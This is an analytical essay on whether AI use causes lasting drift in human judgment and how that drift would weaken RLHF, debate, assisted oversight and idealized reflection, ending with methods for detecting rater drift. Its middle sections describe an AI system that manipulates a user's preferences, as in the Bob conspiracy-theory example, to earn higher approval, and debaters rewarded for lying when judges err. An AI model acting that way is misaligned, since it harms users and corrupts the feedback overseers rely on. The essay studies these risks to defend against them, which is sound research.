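In a pilot study with the same participants, the chatbot argued to some of them for about a week in July that social media is good for mental health, while others got a balanced account. The two groups' opinions differed by 0.17 standard deviations during the pilot, 0.10 three weeks later and 0.03 after about nine weeks, by which time the difference could have been due to chance. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with AI made people less confident in their political views for up to 21 days.

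Even a shift that fades might matter, because a company could keep repeating its argument. But in the main experiment, weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect of covert persuasion grew over the eight weeks.

The persuasion studies also test two supposed differences between AI and older media. Argyle et al. (2025) compared a single generic message with messages tailored to the reader and with interactive conversations, and found little evidence that tailoring or interaction was much more persuasive than the generic message. This counts against the idea that AI's ability to adapt to people makes it especially dangerous to their opinions.

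Training on approval may even discourage open persuasion. Velez and colleagues used a reward model to score covertly and openly persuasive replies to the same messages, and the covert ones scored 0.41 standard deviations higher. A company that trained its chatbot to please people would tend to get one that doesn't lecture them. Training on approval probably also makes chatbots worse for learning. Strömberg and colleagues point out that most Chinese students chose tools that gave them the answer, even though they could use tutoring programs cheaply or for free.

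### The tool or the measurement

The table compares the AI results with some of the earlier ones, in standard deviations. A negative number means that people who had the technology did worse.

| Technology and test | Difference | Length of use | When people took the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculators in class: arithmetic by hand | 0.08 (may be zero) | Weeks to a school year | End of the course |
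| Norwegian cable television: army test | −0.10 | 18 years | While they still had it |
| 3G: mathematics at age 15 | −0.07 | Up to several years | While they still had it |
| Chatbots: mathematics exams (Strömberg and colleagues) | −0.84 | 6 to 10 months | While they still had them |
| ChatGPT: knowledge of AI (Barcaui) | −0.68 | Two weeks | 45 days later |
| Chatbot: fractions, improved version (Liu and colleagues) | −0.20 | About ten minutes | At once |

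In mathematics, the loss among Chinese AI users is twelve times the loss from 3G. Part of this gap arises because the 3G figure averages over everyone in a place, while the Chinese figure covers only students who had used AI for at least six months. Across all students in the county, AI lowered the average exam score by an estimated 9.9 percent, about half the loss among those users. Halving the mathematics loss would still leave it at six times the loss from 3G.

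The tests also differ, because a monthly exam covers what the class has just studied and often resembles the homework. Skipping the homework will lower a student's score much more on such an exam than on an army test of general reasoning. The large Chinese losses are therefore compatible with little or no change in general ability, which none of these studies measured.

AI may also seem to act faster because researchers began studying it sooner than they did search engines. In China, about a fifth of the students still hadn't used AI, and the schools had recorded every exam and the time spent on each assignment. With similar records from the years when teenagers got their first smartphones, researchers might have found larger losses than anyone has reported.

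Researchers tested students without calculators at the end of calculator courses, just as they tested students without GPT Base after practice with it. The calculator students showed almost no average loss, so better measurement can't explain the contrast between the two tools. The most likely explanation is how much of the task each tool takes over. A student with a calculator still has to read the problem and choose a method, while a student with a chatbot can skip both. GPT Tutor, which left most of the work to the student, produced results much closer to those of the calculator trials. Another difference is that teachers had planned lessons around calculators.

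The range of subjects is also new, since no earlier device could do a teenager's homework in politics, physics and English. Chinese students' scores fell in all nine subjects, by about 27 percent in the social sciences, 22 percent in science and mathematics, 17 percent in English and 9 percent in Chinese.

AI's effect on specific skills is "suggested" under the coding rules used for the earlier technologies. Barcaui's trial comes closest to showing a lasting change, but it is too small and flawed to count as "shown". The effects on general ability and on knowledge of one's own limits are "not tested", although the Turkish students didn't notice that they had learned less. The effect on opinions is at most "suggested", since the shifts that researchers tracked lasted for weeks.

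AI therefore belongs in the class, but forecasters should treat changes in skills and changes in opinions separately. For specific skills, they should start from the base rate for earlier technologies (43 percent for any lasting change in the main count) and raise it, because AI can take over more of a task and students readily let it. For opinions, there is no good reason yet to expect more lasting change from chatbots than from television or social media feeds. A covert chatbot changed people's opinions less in eight weeks than X's algorithm did in seven (0.03 compared with 0.12), and no study has followed the large effect of open persuasion long enough to show whether it lasts.

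Whether AI assistants change people's standards of judgment remains untested. The persuasion experiments measured people's opinions of a policy, and the learning studies measured whether people answered correctly. None compared how people rated the same answers before and after months of AI use.

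## Alignment methods that measure AI against human judgment

We can still work out how a lasting change in people's judgment would affect alignment methods. Every alignment method that relies on people measures AI systems against something its designers assume will stay the same. In RLHF, this is people's ratings, collected at one time. In debate and other kinds of assisted oversight, it is a judge's ability to spot errors. In proposals based on idealized reflection, it is a set of starting values and a way of reasoning.

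### Ratings from one period

Developers who use RLHF usually treat each rating as a noisy reading of a stable preference. One rater may be tired and another distracted, but their errors differ in direction and mostly cancel out over thousands of ratings. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* explains why this fails when many raters shift in the same direction. Collecting more ratings then only gives a more precise estimate of the shifted preference. The paper proposes a hypothesis about stressful working conditions and doesn't measure any raters. But the same statistical problem arises when anything else shifts raters together, including a chatbot they all use at home.

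An invented example shows how easily a company could miss judgment drift. Raters judge 100 of a chatbot's answers each year. The company never changes the chatbot, and 20 of the answers are flawed every time. Raters always approve the 80 good answers. In the first year they catch 16 of the flawed ones and approve the other 4. A few years later they catch only 13 and approve 7. The approval rate has gone up:

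first year: 80 + 4 = 84 percent

later year: 80 + 7 = 87 percent

The company would probably report that its chatbot had improved by three points, even though the share of flawed answers among those the raters approved had risen from 4.8 to 8 percent. A real improvement could also produce 87 percent approval. Raters as sharp as those in the first year would approve about that share if only 16 of 100 answers were flawed. Drift could also hide a decline, because with the later raters, nearly 25 of 100 answers could be flawed before approval fell back to 84 percent.

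If the company trains its next model on the later ratings, the reward model will learn to penalize flaws less, because raters now approve 35 percent of flawed answers instead of 20 percent. If raters mostly miss one kind of flaw, such as confident claims without evidence, the language model will learn that it can produce that kind without penalty.

Raters can also become stricter. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) suggests that people who give live feedback to an AI system learning a game reward it at first for trying and later expect results, so the same behavior may earn praise early and criticism later. The evidence is a plot in which similar behavior received different scores. That fits a change in standards, but inconsistent scoring throughout would produce much the same plot.

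Errors from inconsistent raters don't always cancel out. Ghafouri and colleagues analyzed a dataset in which people scored how harmful requests to an AI system were. The less consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale than the more consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of the requests. If AI use made raters less consistent, they might rate requests as less harmful for that reason alone. However, this is only a correlation between raters, and nobody has followed the same people over time.

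### Debate and assisted oversight

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a method for questions that are too hard for a person to judge directly. Two AI systems each give an answer and then take turns making short statements, and a person decides which one gave the most true and useful information. In one example, the question is where to go on vacation. One system suggests Alaska and the other suggests Bali, which is warmer. The first objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge has to recognize that the reply answers the objection, but doesn't have to think of the passport problem unaided.

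The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, two systems trained to beat each other should both become honest, because each would expose the other's lies.

In theory, a judge with modest abilities can then settle very hard questions. Suppose one system states how many prime numbers there are below a billion, and the judge can only add and check whether a single number is prime. The system must also give separate totals for the lower and upper halves of the range. If the overall count is wrong, at least one of those totals must be wrong, and the opposing system says which one. The first system then splits that half in two, and the process repeats. After about 30 rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge checks. This works only if the judge gets that last check right, so a small loss of skill could lead to a wrong answer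 to a question far beyond the judge's ability.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites earlier work arguing that debate helps only when judges have some minimum ability, and calls for experiments to test whether people have it. A simple calculation shows why such a threshold should exist. If judges choose the true answer over a false one in 88 percent of debates, a system that defends the false answer wins 12 percent of the time, and training strongly favors honesty. If judges were right only 55 percent of the time, training would favor honesty only slightly, and below 50 percent it would reward lying.

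In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), human judges chose the right answer in 88 percent of debates. When they heard only one adviser, who might be defending the false answer, they were right 78 percent of the time. In 14 of the single-adviser cases they got wrong, the judge had agreed with an adviser who offered no plausible evidence.

Two earlier studies with human debaters found no significant improvement in judges' accuracy. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that human judges' accuracy rose from 41 to 58 percent after debate. It also reports that the benefit carried over to related topics, where accuracy rose from 51 to 58 percent, but its own statistical test does not support that claim (*p* = 1.0). The finding that weaker AI models do not correct their judgments through debate matters because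 a company worried about its human judges might be tempted to replace them with a weaker AI model that never changes.

Judges also need to know when they are unsure. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) asked judges for probabilities instead of verdicts, so a judge who couldn't follow a debate could report low confidence. Debate should then remain useful as long as judges are not confidently wrong. If the overconfidence people show after using a search engine became lasting, it would remove this protection.

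A simpler kind of assisted oversight gives the rater an AI assistant that looks for flaws. In the example with 20 flawed answers, suppose the assistant misses 2 and the rater, working alone, misses 4. If their errors are unrelated, together they will miss fewer than one on average (20 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.4). If the rater comes to trust the assistant and stops looking, the pair will miss 2. That is still fewer than the rater missed alone, so the company would have no obvious reason to notice that the rater had stopped checking.

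### Answers that a computer can check

Irving and colleagues compare debate to the board game Go. A beginner can't tell whether a champion's move is good, but can watch two champions play to the end and count the score. The rules of the game determine the winner, and they don't change over time.

Formal proofs have the same advantage. A proof checker is a program that tests each step of a proof against fixed rules, so its results don't change if mathematicians become better or worse at their work. Developers can therefore train an AI system on proofs, and on programs that must pass tests, without human ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that rewards from such checks could make human feedback less important, but argue that human preferences are still central to safety training, personalization and evaluation.

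Even in mathematics, people still have to judge whether a formal statement means what they wanted to prove, just as they have to judge whether a program that passes every test does what its users need. Margondai and colleagues recommend that people shift their effort from producing work to specifying and verifying it. This shift would make any lasting loss of skill in specifying or verifying more harmful.

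### Idealized reflection

In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should follow humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought more clearly and were more like the people they wish to be, to the extent that their wishes would then agree. Everyday drift in human judgment affects this proposal less than it affects RLHF. If a biased search page has given someone a false belief, the idealized version of that person would know the facts and no longer hold it.

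But the procedure has to start from actual people, and it needs rules for what counts as thinking more clearly. If one sister trusts doctors and the other has learned to trust only her chatbot, they may disagree more after seeing the same evidence with unlimited time to consider it, because each weighs it by a different rule. If AI systems had changed how most people weigh evidence before anyone ran the procedure, the result could include that change.

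This would not matter if all reasonable starting points led to the same conclusions, but nobody knows whether they do. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) adds that it is far from clear how to put such abstract principles into practice.

### Which change threatens which method

The table matches each method with the kind of lasting change that would probably damage it most.

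| Method | What it holds fixed | Most damaging change |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Ratings at one time | Opinions and standards, because a shared shift goes straight into the reward model |
| Debate | A judge's ability to recognize a refuted claim | A specific skill or general reasoning, because judges miss the decisive error |
| Oversight with an AI assistant | The rater's willingness to check | Knowledge of one's own limits, because raters trust the assistant too much |
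| Idealized reflection | Starting values and a way of reasoning | Standards, because they decide what counts as good reasoning |
| Answers a computer can check | The checker's rules | The specific skill of stating the task correctly |

There is more evidence that earlier technologies changed specific skills than that they changed anything else, so the record gives most reason to worry about debate, which relies on people's skill at following an argument. But the skills people may have lost, such as long division, have little in common with that one. The nearest precedent for RLHF is the lasting shift in Italian votes, which concerned political opinions rather than standards for a good answer.

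### When an AI system can change its judge

Carroll and colleagues consider an AI system that can itself cause drift in raters. In their model, a person can be in any of several states of mind, each with its own reward function for scoring what the AI does. The AI's actions affect the world and can also move the person from one state to another.

In their main example, a system can show a man named Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob doesn't want to see them, so the first one scores −100. It also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on he scores each one at +100. If leaving him alone scores zero, the total after *n* conspiracy theories is

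−100 + 100 × (*n* − 1)

This comes to −100 after one step, 0 after two, 100 after three and 800 after ten. A system that maximizes Bob's approval at each moment will therefore convert him whenever it plans three or more steps ahead. Its objective doesn't have to favor conspiracy theories, because Bob is easier to please once he has changed. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for people with two possible reward functions and a change that can't be undone. If the person's long-run average approval after the change is higher than the best the system could achieve without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change.

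A system that records Bob's preferences at the start and ignores later ones will protect him if he begins as a skeptic. But if he already believes in conspiracy theories when the developers ask, the system will keep showing them to him, and will try to win him back if he loses interest. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking him again each year may not help, because he will probably give the same answer if the system has maintained his beliefs.

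Following people's initial preferences can also make them miserable. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he hates it once he becomes one. A system that follows his original ambition will push him to become a poet and to remain one.

Altogether, Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that an AI system could pursue for someone whose preferences change.

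| Whose preferences count | Main fault |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| The person's at the end | Gives even more freedom to change people, since earlier objections don't count |
| The person's at the start | Locks in early preferences, and can make the person unhappy |
| Those the person would have had without the AI | Rules out improvement through the AI, and can still encourage unwanted influence |
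| The person's at each moment, if the AI leaves their development unchanged | May permit almost no action |
| The person's right now, ignoring the future | Makes the system less capable, and still rewards tricks such as clickbait |
| A set that someone has chosen as correct | Someone has to make the choice |
| All the person's possible preferences, each of which must rate the AI as no worse than inaction | Often permits only inaction |

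They place coherent extrapolated volition in the seventh row and propose the last objective themselves. In Bob's case, that last objective forbids the conspiracy theories, but it would also forbid a lot of ordinary help. A child who hates piano practice now and will love it in five years has the same pattern of scores as Bob, yet most parents would encourage the child. The scores alone can't show which influence is legitimate, so someone has to make a moral judgment.

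These examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would. They also involve more opportunity for lasting influence than current RLHF usually provides. Developers normally keep the reward model fixed while they train the language model, so permanently changing a rater's mind can't increase the language model's reward at that stage. The language model can learn to flatter raters or sound authoritative, which Carroll and colleagues treat as a form of influence, but the effect only needs to last until the rater chooses an answer. Lasting influence could matter across training rounds, when people who have used one version for a year rate the next. The incentive for lasting influence is much stronger if a company trains its system on users' approval over weeks of conversation.

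### Norms and limits in place of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that preferences are the wrong target because they change, depend on context and come from deeper values. They propose aligning each AI system with the norms of its role, which the people affected should agree on. A good assistant, for instance, respects the user's values and lets those values develop without manipulation. They also argue that RLHF already works somewhat like this, because companies ask raters to judge answers against standards of helpfulness, truthfulness or harmlessness rather than report what they enjoy.

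This removes one source of drift, because a rater who has come to like a chatty style can still recognize that an answer is false. But raters still have to apply the norm, and they can get worse at it. In the invented example, they wanted to reject flawed answers as much as before but caught fewer of them. The norms can also shift if AI systems influence the people who agree on them.

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) accept that AI systems will change people's preferences, and they propose limits on how. A system should not increase the conflict between a person's short-term wants and long-term values, or lead them into something they will later regret. It should not shift their preferences too far or too fast, or make their factual beliefs less accurate. When it is unsure what they want, it should keep their options open.

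Bob's case shows why no single limit is enough. The test for regret would not protect him, because it uses his preferences at the end, when he is glad to be a conspiracy theorist. The limits on false beliefs and on large shifts would have to protect him instead. To apply the limit on large shifts, researchers need a baseline estimate of how his preferences would have developed otherwise. Kanwal and Tran suggest that for an educational system the comparison might be with a human tutor. They leave the size of each limit open. A strict limit on speed would also block some changes for the better, such as when a racist gives up his views after one good conversation.

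### Feedback between AI and its users

Influence can also build up across a population. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) describes a loop in which AI systems learn beliefs from people, repeat them to people, and then learn them again. This loop is a problem because it counts the same opinions more than once. A user tells the AI her opinion, and the AI reports a summary of everyone's opinions, including hers. She takes this as independent evidence, becomes more confident, and passes on the extra confidence in her next conversation.

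In their mathematical model, a number of people and one AI system try to estimate an unknown quantity. Everyone keeps receiving fresh evidence. The outcome depends on

number of people × AI's trust in people × people's trust in AI

Trust here is the weight one side gives to the other's stated belief, where 1 means taking it at face value. If the product is at most 1, everyone eventually reaches the truth. If it is above 1, confidence grows faster than the evidence and the group settles on a false answer. With 100 people, this happens if each side gives the other slightly more than a tenth of full weight. If trust stayed the same as the group grew, lock-in would be almost inevitable for a chatbot with millions of users, but Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to give each opinion less weight in larger groups. The model also leaves out fact-checking and anything the AI learns from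 sources other than people.

A language model then simulated 100 people who repeatedly consulted an "authority" that knew only what they had told it. On all four topics, they converged on a view near one extreme. This shows how language models behave when researchers instruct them to trust an authority, but real people may be more stubborn.

The evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analyzed about 838,000 conversations with ChatGPT models over a year and measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages. Variety fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5 Turbo. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three model updates they could test. Among the most active users, six measures showed a loss of variety after updates, but only two of these results were statistically significant. Even a clear decline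 would be indirect evidence of lock-in, because people may write about fewer topics without changing their beliefs about them.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the concern to whole cultures. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an idea that ruined its followers' communities tended to disappear with them. If AI systems write, select and pass on much of a culture, this limit weakens. The raters who judge AI systems get their values from the same culture, so in the extreme case, comparing an AI system with human ratings would partly mean comparing it with the output of earlier AI systems.

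There is little direct evidence for this scenario. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such accounts, says they share the assumption that AI will keep advancing without interruption while people gradually lose influence. But the loop in which AI shapes culture and culture shapes raters doesn't require that assumption, and even today's systems could cause a weak version of the loop.

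### Change for the better

Human judgment has always changed, and many of the changes were improvements. A reward model trained on the opinions of American voters in 1850 would have given high scores to many answers defending slavery. Kanwal and Tran cite international surveys showing that values differ between generations, partly because of the conditions people grew up in. An alignment method that required human values to stay fixed would have failed in every century, so changing values alone can't be the problem.

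This reply works well when raters' standards change but poorly when their skill declines. Raters who miss more factual errors than before have become worse judges by any standard, including their own. When raters start to accept jokes they used to find offensive, people have to argue about whether this is progress, because no measurement can settle it.

A second reply is that institutions adapt. People learned to distrust spam, and schools and newspapers now warn about online radicalization. Kulveit and colleagues agree that societies develop such "antibodies", but describe the process as slow and painful. They worry that AI will produce new forms of manipulation faster than people learn to recognize them. Companies can rewrite their instructions to raters in a week, but only after someone notices that the ratings have changed.

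Freezing the standard would be the most direct protection against changes in raters' judgment, but it would also preserve today's mistakes, as in Bob's case. A company can avoid both dangers by keeping a record of old judgments without being bound by them. It can then see that its raters have changed and decide how to respond.

### Detecting drift

Exam boards have a similar problem. If the average score rises from one year to the next, either the students were better or the questions were easier. To find out which, the boards put some of the same questions, called anchor items, in both exams. If students do no better on the anchor items, the rest of the exam was probably easier, and the board adjusts the scores.

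A company could do the same with ratings. It would seal away a set of answers with known flaws, keep them out of training, and mix some into the raters' ordinary work each year. In the invented example, raters would catch 80 percent of the sealed flaws in the first year and 65 percent later. The company could then correct the later result. Raters rejected 13 of the 100 new answers, and they now catch 65 percent of flaws, so the estimated number of flawed answers is

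13 / 0.65 = 20

That is the correct number, and it shows that the chatbot hasn't improved.

The set has to be fairly large. With only 20 flawed answers, a fall from 16 catches to 13 could easily be chance. To have a good chance of detecting a drop from 80 to 65 percent, the company would need about 140 flawed answers in each round, if one rater judged each answer. Some of the same people should rate in both rounds so that the company can tell whether its raters have changed or it has hired different ones. They should not see the same items every time, or they will remember them. This would cost little compared with collecting ratings for training, and Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that even a small set of repeated items would be useful.

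The correction assumes that new flaws are about as hard to spot as the sealed ones. This becomes less likely as AI systems improve, since a 2026 chatbot's mistakes may be obvious to someone who would miss a 2030 chatbot's. The company would have to add new items every year and use them alongside some of the old ones, as exam boards do. It could test debate judges in the same way, using debates where it knows the true answer.

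*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists annotator drift among the common errors in preference data and recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits. In calibration, raters practice on examples with agreed scores. If those scores are ten years old, raters learn to repeat the judgments of ten years ago. This is fine for factual errors, but for questions of value it keeps the standard from changing.

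A company could measure how much its raters depend on AI by assigning a random tenth of each batch to raters with no assistant and comparing the two groups' results on the sealed items. Unaided raters may do worse on difficult answers, so they shouldn't replace the others. They also use AI at home like everyone else, so if AI had shifted the standards of the whole population, both groups would have moved together and the comparison would show no difference. Only a comparison with the old ratings of the sealed items would reveal the shift.

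For questions of value, the sealed set should include answers that people disagreed about, and the company should keep raters' scores and their written reasons. If raters in 2036 approve of an answer that raters in 2026 rejected, someone can show them the original objection. If they have a good reply, the standard may have improved. But if they agree with the objection and say they hadn't thought of it, they have probably stopped noticing something they still care about.
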